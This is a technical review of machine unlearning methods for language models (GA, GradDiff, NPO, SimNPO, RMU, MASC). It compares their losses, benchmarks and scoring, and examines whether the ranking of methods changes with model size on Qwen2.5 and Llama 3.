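# How language model size changes which unlearning method works best

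## The methods, the measures and how a ranking is compared across model sizes

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Large language models learn from huge collections of text, and some of what they learn is later unwanted, such as private details about people who can invoke a legal right to be forgotten, passages from copyrighted books, and technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on the problem, all published since 2021.

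The forget set contains the examples a model should lose, and the retain set contains those on which its behaviour should stay the same. In principle, the perfect solution is to retrain the model from scratch on everything except the forget set, so that it never learns that knowledge. Retraining a large model takes far too much compute, and outsiders rarely have the training data, so researchers look for less demanding procedures that adjust the existing model and come close to the same result.

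Researchers rank these procedures mostly on open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Deployed models can be much larger, and few groups have compared methods above that range. If method A beats method B at 1 billion parameters but loses to it at 8 billion (a rank reversal), researchers who test only the smaller model will choose the wrong method for the larger one. A larger model might also forget more selectively, losing the forget set and little else. Or it might forget only shallowly, no longer giving the answer in the tested form but retaining knowledge that can be recovered in another way. The damage to the model's remaining abilities, called its utility, might also grow or shrink with size.

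An unlearning experiment usually starts in one of two ways. Researchers may take a pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further on a small dataset) on the forget set and the retain set together, so that it certainly knows the material. They then apply the unlearning method and measure forgetting and utility. This approach gives good control and makes a retrained model practical to produce, because researchers only need to fine-tune the same pretrained model on the retain set alone. However, the preparatory fine-tuning can damage the model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared models before and after this step on two common benchmarks and found that their ability to follow instructions had dropped substantially before any unlearning began. Researchers may instead skip the preparation and unlearn something that the pretrained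 model already knows. They then have no retrained model to compare with, and they work toward the looser goal of removing the forget material while preserving everything else.

### Five losses

GA, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU are the methods that come up most often in comparisons across sizes. All of them continue training with an altered objective,

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta)$$

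where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_f$ is a loss on the forget set, $L_r$ is a loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts. For all but RMU the basic quantity is $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$.

Gradient ascent (GA) uses the average log-probability of the forget answers as its forget loss, and in its pure form it has no retain loss at all:

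$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Minimizing this runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so the forget answers become less and less likely. But the logarithm has no lower bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple classifier to show that an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of roughly constant size. The model therefore keeps drifting at a steady rate throughout training and ends up producing gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. In *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GA reduced a utility score from 0.62 to 0.00 on Llama-2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

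GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{GradDiff} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

It trains the model to make the forget answers less likely and the retain answers more likely. In the same test it kept utility at 0.56. The forget term still has no lower bound, so the results depend heavily on the choice of $\lambda$ and on when training stops.

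Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the forget loss. Writing $\pi_{ref}$ for the probability under the starting model and $\beta > 0$ for a setting,

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO lowers each forget answer relative to where it started and eases off as the answer becomes unlikely. One can see the easing off in the gradient, which is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight,

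$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the first step the two probabilities are equal and $w = 1$, so NPO begins as GA does. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, and an answer of 40 tokens (word pieces), an average fall of about 40 per cent in each token's probability lowers the log-probability of the whole answer by 20 and the weight to about 0.24. When the log-probability has fallen by 50, the weight is about 0.01 and NPO has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower than under GA, and that NPO turns back into GA as $\beta$ goes to zero. Researchers nearly always add a retain term.

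SimNPO removes the starting model from the formula and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ instead:

$$L_{SimNPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\gamma$ is a margin that is usually zero. SimNPO lowers the probability of a forget answer more strongly when the answer is short or the model still gives it a high per-token probability. Fan, Liu and colleagues designed it to fix what they see as a bias in NPO. Among answers with the same current probability, NPO gives less weight to those the starting model knew well, so it acts most weakly on the most firmly memorized answers.

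Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves output probabilities alone and works on activations, the internal values that a model computes as it reads. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer, $M_{ref}(x)$ those of the starting model, $u$ a random vector and $c$ a scale:

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\,\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\,\|M_\theta(x) - M_{ref}(x)\|^2$$

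RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on forget text and preserves them on retain text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their first version, called CUT, instead moved activations along a direction computed from pairs of prompts, one casting the model as a novice in the hazardous subject and the other as an expert. They found it sufficient to compute the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which let them unlearn on a model with 34 billion parameters.

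None of these formulas includes model size, but size can still affect how their settings behave. RMU requires a layer and a scale $c$. A 16-layer model and a 32-layer model have no obvious layer in common, and activations differ in magnitude between models, so the same $c$ can have a large effect on one and a small effect on another. NPO's weight depends on how far each answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, so the effect of $\beta$ depends on how likely the starting model was to give that answer. Anyone who reuses settings at a different size assumes that these differences don't matter, usually without checking.

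### Benchmarks and scores

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, so that no pretrained model could have seen the facts before. The starting model is fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs and then has to unlearn those about 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two forget sets of real text, one of BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the other of the Harry Potter novels. It tests eight methods, all on models with 7 billion parameters.

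WMDP, from Li and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The unlearning method is applied using only related text, such as biology papers, and not the questions themselves. The model needs no preparatory fine-tuning because it has already learned much of the material.

Benchmarks measure forgetting differently. TOFU reports ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. It also reports a truth ratio, which divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer (both adjusted for length). The truth ratio can reveal when a model no longer repeats the trained sentence but still gives the right fact a higher probability than the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues use it to calculate "forget quality", the p-value of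 a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between them. TOFU's utility score combines results on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts.

MUSE tests whether the model can continue a passage from the forget set word for word, and separately whether it can answer questions about the set's content. The utility score comes from the same kind of question about the retain set. A privacy score measures whether an outsider could detect that the forget set was in the training data. It also penalizes unlearning that goes too far, because an abnormally low probability on the forget set can reveal that the model was trained on it.

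The WMDP score is accuracy, and random guessing scores 25 per cent. General tests, mainly the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, measure utility. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that the biosecurity test has 1,273 questions. At an accuracy near 30 per cent, the sampling of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a one-point gap between two methods may not reflect a real difference.

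The ranking can depend on the choice of score alone. Fan, Wang and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biosecurity material from Llama-3 8B. Multiple-choice accuracy was almost the same after NPO and RMU, at 28 and 27 per cent. They then had the models answer in free text, and a separate model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The share that did fell from 0.70 before unlearning to 0.02 for NPO and 0.16 for RMU. Much of NPO's apparent success was probably due to a damaged ability to generate text, since some of its replies only repeated a scrap of text and MMLU was 0.46 after NPO, compared with 0.60 after RMU. A claim that the ranking changes with size is therefore incomplete without the score used, and it is stronger if a second score gives the same result.

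### What has to stay fixed

Suppose a team applies four unlearning methods to a 1-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model, and the methods' ranking changes. Size may be the cause, but several other things tend to change with it.

How well each starting model knew the forget set is the one that I would expect to be overlooked most often, were it not

 that Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, have measured it: they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU, and the larger ones memorized it more firmly. Firmly memorized material is harder to remove, and not equally so for every method. Fan, Liu and colleagues found that on strongly memorized examples NPO's forget quality could drop to nearly zero, while SimNPO coped better. Put the two findings together and SimNPO should gain on NPO as models grow, simply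 because the starting models know more. That is a guess, since the TOFU and MUSE experiments behind SimNPO all used 7-billion-parameter models. If it is right, the resulting rank reversal would have more to do with memorization than with size as such, and a small model trained for longer might show it too.

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune each model until it reaches the same score on the forget set, instead of giving every size the same number of passes through the data. But a small model then needs more passes, which may damage its general ability. Where scores can't be matched, as on WMDP, one can report forgetting as a share of what the model knew beforehand. Li and colleagues ran CUT on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the smaller model and from 76.3 to 30.9 on the larger, a drop of 36 points against 45. Measured from the 25 per cent expected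 from guessing, however, both models lost close to nine tenths of their original score.

Tuning effort can matter as much as anything else on the list, as two sets of results on MUSE's Harry Potter task show. Fan, Liu and colleagues and Di Gennaro and colleagues both used the 7-billion-parameter model ICLM-7B, and both report how much retain-set knowledge survived, on a scale to 100. Their scores for SimNPO are close, at 48.27 and 47.79. For GradDiff, the first team reports 0.13 and the second 41.23. For NPO with a retain term, the scores are 23.71 and 67.74. SimNPO therefore beats NPO by about 25 points in the first paper and loses to it by about 20 in the second, even though the model is the same size. The teams paired NPO with different retain terms, and their code and settings probably differed too. Unless such differences can be ruled out, a rank reversal between a small and a large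 model is weak evidence that size caused it.

Equal effort means trying the same number of settings at each size, over a range wide enough to contain the best one, and picking the winner by the same rule. Fan, Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates, retain weights from 1 to 5 and $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for a single 8-billion-parameter model. Repeating such a search at every size multiplies the computation, so researchers may be tempted to tune at one size and reuse those settings at the others. A method whose best settings change with size will then seem to get worse as models grow.

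Model family is easier to control in principle, since several developers publish the same design at different sizes, but many papers still mix families. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) ran TOFU on Phi-1.5B and Llama-2 7B, which come from different companies and were trained on different data. It also followed the original TOFU recipe in preparing them with different learning rates. Any contrast between the two models' results could come from these differences rather than from size. Agreement between them is a little more informative. GradDiff lost a lot of utility on both models, and a weakness that appears despite so many differences is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

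A ranking also depends on the level of forgetting at which utility is measured, because every method trades one against the other and a method that does nothing loses no utility. On Llama-2 7B with 10 per cent of the TOFU authors to forget, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that RMU kept utility at 0.618, the best of the five methods described above and close to the starting model's 0.628. But RMU had hardly forgotten anything, with ROUGE-L on the forget set still at 0.92, against 0.98 at the start and 0.40 for the retrained model. GradDiff reached 0.40 but its utility fell to 0.561, so ranking the two by utility alone would reward RMU for failing to forget.

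A fair comparison saves the model at intervals throughout each method's run and compares utility between saved models that have forgotten equally much. If a retrained model of the same size exists, its level of forgetting is a sensible target. Some methods may never reach the target at some sizes, and the ranking should record these cases as failures, whatever the utility score.

### Absolute and relative utility

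Absolute utility is the score after unlearning, and relative utility is that score divided by the starting model's. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as the CUT results on WMDP show. MMLU fell from 58.5 to 57.0 on Zephyr-7B and from 72.9 to 69.0 on Yi-34B. The larger model still scored 12 points higher after unlearning, but it kept 94.7 per cent of its original score while the smaller one kept 97.4 per cent. Absolute utility is useful for choosing a model to deploy, but testing whether unlearning becomes more or less selective with size requires relative utility.

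These figures cover only two models from two families, so they cannot establish a trend. Li and colleagues tested the rival methods only at 7 billion parameters, so there is no ranking at 34 billion to compare.

Dividing each method's utility score by a reference model's score does not change the order of methods at a single size if they share a starting model and a single utility score, because every score is divided by the same number. It does matter when comparing how utility loss changes as models grow. The choice of denominator then needs some care on TOFU and MUSE, where the preparatory fine-tuning has already damaged the model. Dividing by the fine-tuned model's score leaves out that damage, while dividing by the original pretrained model's score counts it as part of the loss from unlearning.

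### Kendall's tau

To say how far two rankings agree, one can use Kendall's rank correlation. Take every pair of methods and check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. If they do, the pair is concordant, and if not, it is discordant. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The value is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones.

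In an invented example, four methods rank A, B, C, D at 1 billion parameters and A, C, B, D at 8 billion. Only B and C change order, so five of the six pairs of methods are concordant and one is discordant, which gives $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

With only four methods, a $\tau$ of 0.67 is weak evidence of agreement, though it sounds fairly strong. Four methods can be ordered in only 24 ways. One order matches the first ranking perfectly and three differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of scoring 0.67 or better, and a one in 24 chance of matching perfectly. Each further swap can lower $\tau$ by a third, so two more are enough to bring it from 0.67 to zero, which means no relation between the rankings. With eight methods there would be 28 pairs, and a single swap would change $\tau$ by only 0.07. The comparison on Llama 3 at 1, 3 and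 8 billion parameters, which does contain a rank reversal, has four methods.

Scores also vary somewhat with the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Di Gennaro and colleagues report averages with standard deviations for TOFU. Their own method, MASC, which stops training once the forget answers no longer dominate the alternatives, scored 0.629 on forgetting (one minus ROUGE-L), with a standard deviation of 0.142. GradDiff scored 0.598, with a standard deviation of 0.020. If the spread reflects variation between runs and is roughly bell-shaped, a single run of each would put GradDiff ahead about four times in ten. On the same assumptions, NPO (0.366) and SimNPO (0.349) would swap places in about one comparison in four.

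A swap between two nearly tied methods lowers $\tau$ as much as a swap between two methods that are far apart. A study with one seed per size can therefore produce a $\tau$ of 0.67 when one close pair flips by chance, or 0.33 when two do, even if the true order of the methods never changed. It can also miss a real reversal. Repeated seeds at every size would remove much of this uncertainty. Where those are missing, the gap between the two methods that changed places is more informative than $\tau$.

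## Fictitious authors on Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Early results suggested that larger models would be easier to unlearn. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, ran plain gradient ascent on three models from the open GPT-Neo family, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They skipped the preparatory fine-tuning and chose 200-token passages from the models' pretraining text that were known to be fairly easy to extract. Each run unlearned 32 passages at once and continued until the model reproduced them no better than text it had never seen. The scores below are averages over five random choices of passages.

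| Parameters | Nine classification tests, before and after | Four dialogue tasks, before and after | Passes through the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43.4, 39.9 | 9.4, 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.8, 49.7 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 52.3, 51.9 | 11.5, 11.1 | 10.8 |

The smallest model kept 28 per cent of its dialogue score and the largest kept 97 per cent. The larger models also needed fewer passes, even though they had memorized the passages more firmly. Before unlearning, the largest predicted 93 per cent of the tokens correctly and the smallest 77 per cent. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are "strong unlearners". Their comparison of utility is fairer than many later ones because every run had to reach a similar standard of forgetting.

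The team used one learning rate at all three sizes, and a rate that suits the largest model may be too harsh for the smallest. When they unlearned 128 passages at once, general ability fell substantially at every size, but unlearning them in four successive batches of 32 avoided nearly all of the damage. They also tested only one method that changes the model's parameters, so we can't tell from their results whether a ranking of such methods holds across sizes.

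The stronger memorization in the larger GPT-Neo models fits a wider pattern. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the amount of training text a model repeats grows in proportion to the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same amount. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) puts that increase at 19 per cent. The pattern was less consistent when Carlini and colleagues extended their analysis across model families.

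Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, later estimated a model's storage capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used that figure to predict how much of a synthetic dataset very small models would memorize, with an average error below 2 per cent. At that rate, a model with 0.5 billion parameters could store more than 200 megabytes, while TOFU's 4,000 short question-answer pairs take up perhaps one or two. Pretraining has presumably used much of that capacity, but lack of capacity still seems an unlikely reason for a small model to memorize TOFU poorly. It probably learns less from each pass over the data, in which case extra passes would narrow the gap with larger models.

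Di Gennaro and colleagues studied what happens to this extra memorization when a model has to unlearn it. They used Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on all the TOFU authors, then made it unlearn 10 per cent of them using either SimNPO or their own method, MASC.

### MASC's loss and stopping rule

MASC (margin self-correction) works on one token at a time. Given the question and the correct answer up to some point, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. MASC compares the logit $z(y_t)$ of the correct token with the logits of the strongest alternatives, a set $S$ of 10 tokens in the TOFU experiments:

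$$m_t = z(y_t) - \log \sum_{v \in S} e^{z(v)}$$

This margin is large when the correct token clearly beats its rivals. If one keeps only these 11 tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the correct token's share is $1/(1+e^{-m_t})$. The team counted a token as suppressed once its share was 0.70 or less, which corresponds to a margin of $\tau = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The loss for each token is

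$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\max\big(0,\; m_t - (\tau - \eta)\big)$$

with $\eta = 0.25$, so training continues to push a little past the threshold and stops pushing at a margin of 0.60.

At a margin of 4, the correct token has a share of 0.98 and the loss is about 13.6. A training step lowers that token's logit and raises those of the 10 alternatives, the strongest ones most. This push on the logits is equally strong at a margin of 1 and disappears at a margin of 0.60. NPO's push instead weakens according to the probability of the whole answer. MASC also has a retain loss, which penalizes any change from the starting model's predictions on retain text.

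The stopping rule uses the same margin. At intervals during training, the procedure samples 8 to 16 forget examples from outside the current batch and counts the tokens whose margin is still above $\tau$. On TOFU, training ends when those tokens make up 47.5 per cent or less of the total. Training took about 80 steps and 88 seconds on Llama-2 7B, compared with 542 seconds for SimNPO's fixed schedule.

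Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that suppressing enough tokens limits verbatim recall. If 21 tokens of a 40-token answer have a share of 0.70 or less, the probability that the model gives the exact answer is at most $0.7^{21}$, or about 0.0006. The proof doesn't cover paraphrases of the answer. It also applies only to answers that individually meet the condition, whereas the stopping rule averages over a small sample, so some answers may not meet it.

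Forgetting also depends on the number of alternatives. With 1,000 instead of 10, forgetting, measured as one minus ROUGE-L, drops from 0.70 to 0.37. The combined weight of the 1,000 alternatives makes every margin smaller, so training stops after 74 steps instead of 82 and suppresses the correct tokens less.

### Recall before unlearning

After the fine-tuning, the team measured ROUGE on the original forget questions and on reworded versions. They fitted a power law to each score, $s(N) = C N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the reworded ones. In these fits, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters doubles the score on the original questions but raises the score on the reworded ones by only about a third.

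Some of this growth does not come from memorizing the authors. Before any TOFU training, Qwen2.5 scored 0.198 on the original questions at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.425 at 7 billion, even though the authors are fictitious. Larger models probably reuse more of the question's wording and answer in fuller sentences, which increases the overlap. A power law fitted to the four scores from before training has an exponent of about 0.33, which is larger than the exponent after training.

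The difference between the two kinds of recall is better evidence. Without TOFU training, the models scored almost the same on original and reworded questions (0.425 and 0.405 at 7 billion parameters), so the faster growth of verbatim recall must come from the fine-tuning. The exact exponents are less reliable, because the verbatim score was close to its maximum of 1 at 7 billion parameters.

### Flat forget scores

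Unlearning removed most of the differences between sizes. SimNPO's fitted verbatim score on the forget set is 0.38 at both 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and MASC's rises only from 0.39 to 0.41. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that the memorization left after unlearning hardly depends on size.

For these forget scores, R-squared, the share of the variation that a fitted line explains, is 0.34 to 0.45. That is too low to support a reliable scaling law, but the scores could still be flat, since a nearly horizontal line has little variation to explain. Calculated from the published slopes and R-squared values, the standard deviation between sizes is about 1 per cent of the score for SimNPO's verbatim recall and about 8 per cent for MASC's paraphrase recall, the most variable of the four.

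The meaning of the flat scores is less clear. MASC stops when a set share of forget tokens is no longer dominant, so if the team used the same tolerance at every model size, the rule nearly guarantees similar forget scores. SimNPO has no such rule, so its result is more informative.

A score of 0.38 may also represent different amounts of forgetting at the two sizes. It is nearly twice what the 0.5-billion model scored before training on TOFU, but slightly below what the 7-billion model scored at that stage. The small model may therefore have kept much of what it learned while the large one lost all of it. These earlier scores are an imperfect reference because the models had not yet learned TOFU's style of answer. A retrained model at each size would resolve the question, but the paper reports one only for Llama-2 7B. Neither ROUGE score can detect knowledge that survives in some other form.

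### The utility fits

Utility does rise with size. The fits are

$$U_{SimNPO} = 0.4656\,N^{0.1489}, \qquad U_{MASC} = 0.4451\,N^{0.1572}$$

with R-squared values of 0.988 and 0.964. At 0.5 billion parameters they give about 0.42 for SimNPO and 0.40 for MASC, and at 7 billion about 0.62 and 0.60. SimNPO is ahead by roughly 0.02 throughout, so the fitted lines contain no rank reversal.

MASC's line is slightly steeper, however, and the two would eventually meet at

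$$N = \left(\frac{0.4656}{0.4451}\right)^{1/(0.1572-0.1489)} \approx 230$$

The fitted lines meet at 230 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest model in the study, and this figure is worthless as a forecast. The exponents differ by 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.024, estimated from the R-squared values and assuming the errors in the two fits are independent. The data are therefore compatible with lines that never meet at larger sizes.

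The crossing point is also impossible, because utility there would be about 1.04 and the score cannot exceed 1. Any power law with a positive exponent grows without limit, so it must eventually fail for a bounded score. These two reach 1 at around 170 billion parameters, but they could be badly wrong well before that. An alternative is a curve that levels off, such as a straight line for $\log\big(U/(1-U)\big)$ against $\log N$. Drawn through SimNPO's fitted values at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, this curve stays within about 0.01 of the power law between those sizes, but at 70 billion it gives 0.77 and the power law gives 0.88. We can't determine which curve is right from four models between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

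SimNPO's lead is also fragile. On Llama-2 7B, MASC has the higher utility, at 0.666. The paper lists SimNPO's utility there as 0.596 in one table and 0.614 in another, a discrepancy as large as the gap between the two methods on Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters.

### Starting utility

A larger model may score higher after unlearning simply because it scored higher beforehand. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report utility before unlearning at each size, but Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, do so for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also used TOFU with 10 per cent of the authors to forget, and averaged their results over three seeds. The models' utility scores were 0.533, 0.593 and 0.604 before unlearning and 0.531, 0.578 and 0.616 after SimNPO, so they kept 99.6, 97.5 and 102.1 per cent of their starting utility. Absolute utility rose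 with size here too, but most of the rise was there before unlearning.

Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Di Gennaro and colleagues' SimNPO fit rises by 26 per cent, while the starting utility measured by Yang and colleagues rises by 13 per cent. If the two teams' starting models were alike, higher starting scores would explain roughly half of the gain, and less damage would explain the rest.

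That condition may well not hold, because starting utility varies a great deal with the model and its preparation. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) reports 0.622 for Llama-2 7B and 0.760 for Qwen-3-8B, a larger gap than Yang and colleagues found between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Among the Llama 3 models that Yang and colleagues prepared, starting utility fell with size, from 0.654 at 3 billion parameters to 0.597 at 8 billion.

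Their forget scores do not follow the flat pattern. After SimNPO, ROUGE-L on the forget set was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.30 from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, and the average probability of a forget answer fell from 0.39 to 0.05. The team trained every size for 10 passes at the same learning rate, so the result is consistent with the older GPT-Neo finding that larger models need fewer passes to forget. The trend was weaker when only 5 per cent of the authors had to be forgotten, at 0.40, 0.42 and 0.33.

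Both teams thus found a better trade-off on the larger Qwen2.5 models. One team saw the benefit mainly in utility and the other mainly in forgetting, but different training lengths could easily explain that difference.

### Four methods on the same models

SimNPO and MASC form only one pair whose ranking can change with model size. Yang and colleagues also ran GradDiff, NPO and RMU, all with a retain term, as baselines for their own method. Their utility scores after unlearning 10 per cent of the fictitious authors were as follows.

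| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.542 | 0.594 | 0.618 |
| RMU | 0.538 | 0.587 | 0.617 |
| SimNPO | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0.616 |
| GradDiff | 0.433 | 0.544 | 0.464 |

The order is the same at all three sizes, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for every pair. A combined forgetting score, which covers word overlap, answer probability, truth ratio and how easily the answers can be extracted, gives a different order (GradDiff, RMU, NPO, SimNPO) that is also the same at every size. This is the best evidence for stable rankings within Qwen2.5, although the top three methods differ in utility by only about 0.001 at 7 billion parameters and could easily swap places in another set of runs.

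NPO also changes greatly with model size in a way that the utility scores don't reflect. The team measured extraction strength on the retain set, which is how much of an answer the model can complete word for word from its opening. The starting models scored between 0.96 and 0.98. After NPO the score was 0.38 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.31 at 3 billion and 0.73 at 7 billion, while after SimNPO it stayed between 0.82 and 0.87. NPO had the highest utility at the two smaller sizes even though it removed most of the models' verbatim recall of answers they were supposed to keep. At 7 billion it removed far less and scored 0.002 higher than RMU, the only change of order on this measure. In the runs with 5 per cent of the authors, NPO improved similarly with size, from 0.34 to 0.47 to 0.73.

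These results don't clearly support the idea that SimNPO should gain on NPO as models grow and memorize more firmly. With 10 per cent of the authors to forget, NPO's lead in forgetting does shrink, from 0.47 points on a ten-point scale at 3 billion parameters to 0.10 at 7 billion. But with 5 per cent to forget, SimNPO's lead shrinks from 0.56 points at 1.5 billion to 0.12 at 7 billion.

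## Four methods on Llama 3 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

The order of four methods stayed the same as Qwen2.5 models grew, but it changes with size on Meta's Llama 3. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests GA, GradDiff, NPO and RMU on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. When the facts to be forgotten are well known, RMU beats NPO at 3 billion parameters but loses to it at 8 billion.

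The team mainly wanted to know whether a famous fact is harder to remove than an obscure one. Their benchmark, UNLamb, has 11,600 short questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They measure a question's popularity by its subject's average monthly Wikipedia page views. In the main comparison, the 1,160 least popular questions form a rare forget set, the 1,160 most popular form a popular forget set, and the remaining 80 per cent form the retain set.

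A pretrained model may already know these facts, unlike those about TOFU's invented authors. On the most popular 15 per cent of questions, the 8-billion-parameter model had a ROUGE-L of 0.536 before any preparation, compared with 0.099 for the 1-billion-parameter model. On the rarest 15 per cent, no model scored above 0.051.

Borisiuk and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on all 11,600 questions for five passes. They used LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

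$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has rank at most $r$, and $a$ sets the strength of the correction. The team chose $r = 32$ and $a = 64$, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. They then unlearned one forget set at a time, again with LoRA, for two passes at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. In a grid search, one pass had usually left the facts in place, and three or more had wrecked the model. They report one configuration for all methods and sizes, and one random seed, although a full cycle took only about 12 hours on one GPU.

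The team defines NPO without its usual retain term and sets $\beta$ to 1 instead of the usual 0.1. The larger $\beta$ makes NPO's weight on an answer shrink much sooner. Once the answer's probability has fallen a hundredfold, the weight is about 0.02 with $\beta = 1$, compared with 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Each cell below gives ROUGE-L on the forget set, where lower is better, and then on the retain set, where higher is better.

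| Method | Rare, 1B | Rare, 3B | Rare, 8B | Popular, 1B | Popular, 3B | Popular, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.160, 0.129 | 0.211, 0.341 | 0.969, 0.989 | 0.456, 0.129 | 0.816, 0.341 | 1.000, 0.989 |
| GA | 0.019, 0.056 | 0.051, 0.133 | 0.633, 0.867 | 0.100, 0.077 | 0.087, 0.088 | 0.191, 0.409 |
| GradDiff | 0.130, 0.128 | 0.048, 0.322 | 0.852, 0.978 | 0.325, 0.122 | 0.525, 0.322 | 0.998, 0.990 |
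| NPO | 0.074, 0.091 | 0.047, 0.228 | 0.763, 0.936 | 0.129, 0.090 | 0.535, 0.127 | 0.411, 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.128, 0.087 | 0.186, 0.236 | 0.726, 0.622 | 0.354, 0.101 | 0.532, 0.247 | 0.882, 0.596 |

### NPO against RMU on popular facts

At 3 billion parameters, RMU is clearly a better choice than NPO. The two methods forget the popular facts equally well, with scores of 0.532 for RMU and 0.535 for NPO, but RMU retains more. Its retain score is 0.247, or 72 per cent of the starting model's 0.341, while NPO's is 0.127, or 37 per cent.

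At 8 billion parameters, NPO beats RMU at both forgetting and retention. NPO lowers the forget score to 0.411 and keeps a retain score of 0.831, while RMU lowers the forget score only to 0.882 and keeps a retain score of 0.596.

The difference of 0.003 in forgetting at 3 billion parameters is too small to be meaningful, since the choice of 1,160 questions alone can produce a standard error of up to 0.015. The gaps in retention, 0.120 in RMU's favour and 0.235 in NPO's, are much larger than the corresponding standard error, which is at most about 0.005 because the retain set has about 9,280 questions. Another seed might change these gaps, but the change would have to be large to erase them.

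The team also scored two groups of retain questions close to the forget set, roughly 200 that share a subject with a forgotten fact and about 1,700 that share an answer. The same reversal appears in both. On shared subjects, RMU scores 0.192 and NPO 0.055 at 3 billion parameters, but at 8 billion RMU scores 0.389 and NPO 0.773. On shared answers, RMU scores 0.468 and NPO 0.308 at 3 billion, then 0.696 and 0.834 at 8 billion. These questions belong to the retain set, so they are not independent evidence, but they show that the reversal isn't limited to facts far from the forgotten ones.

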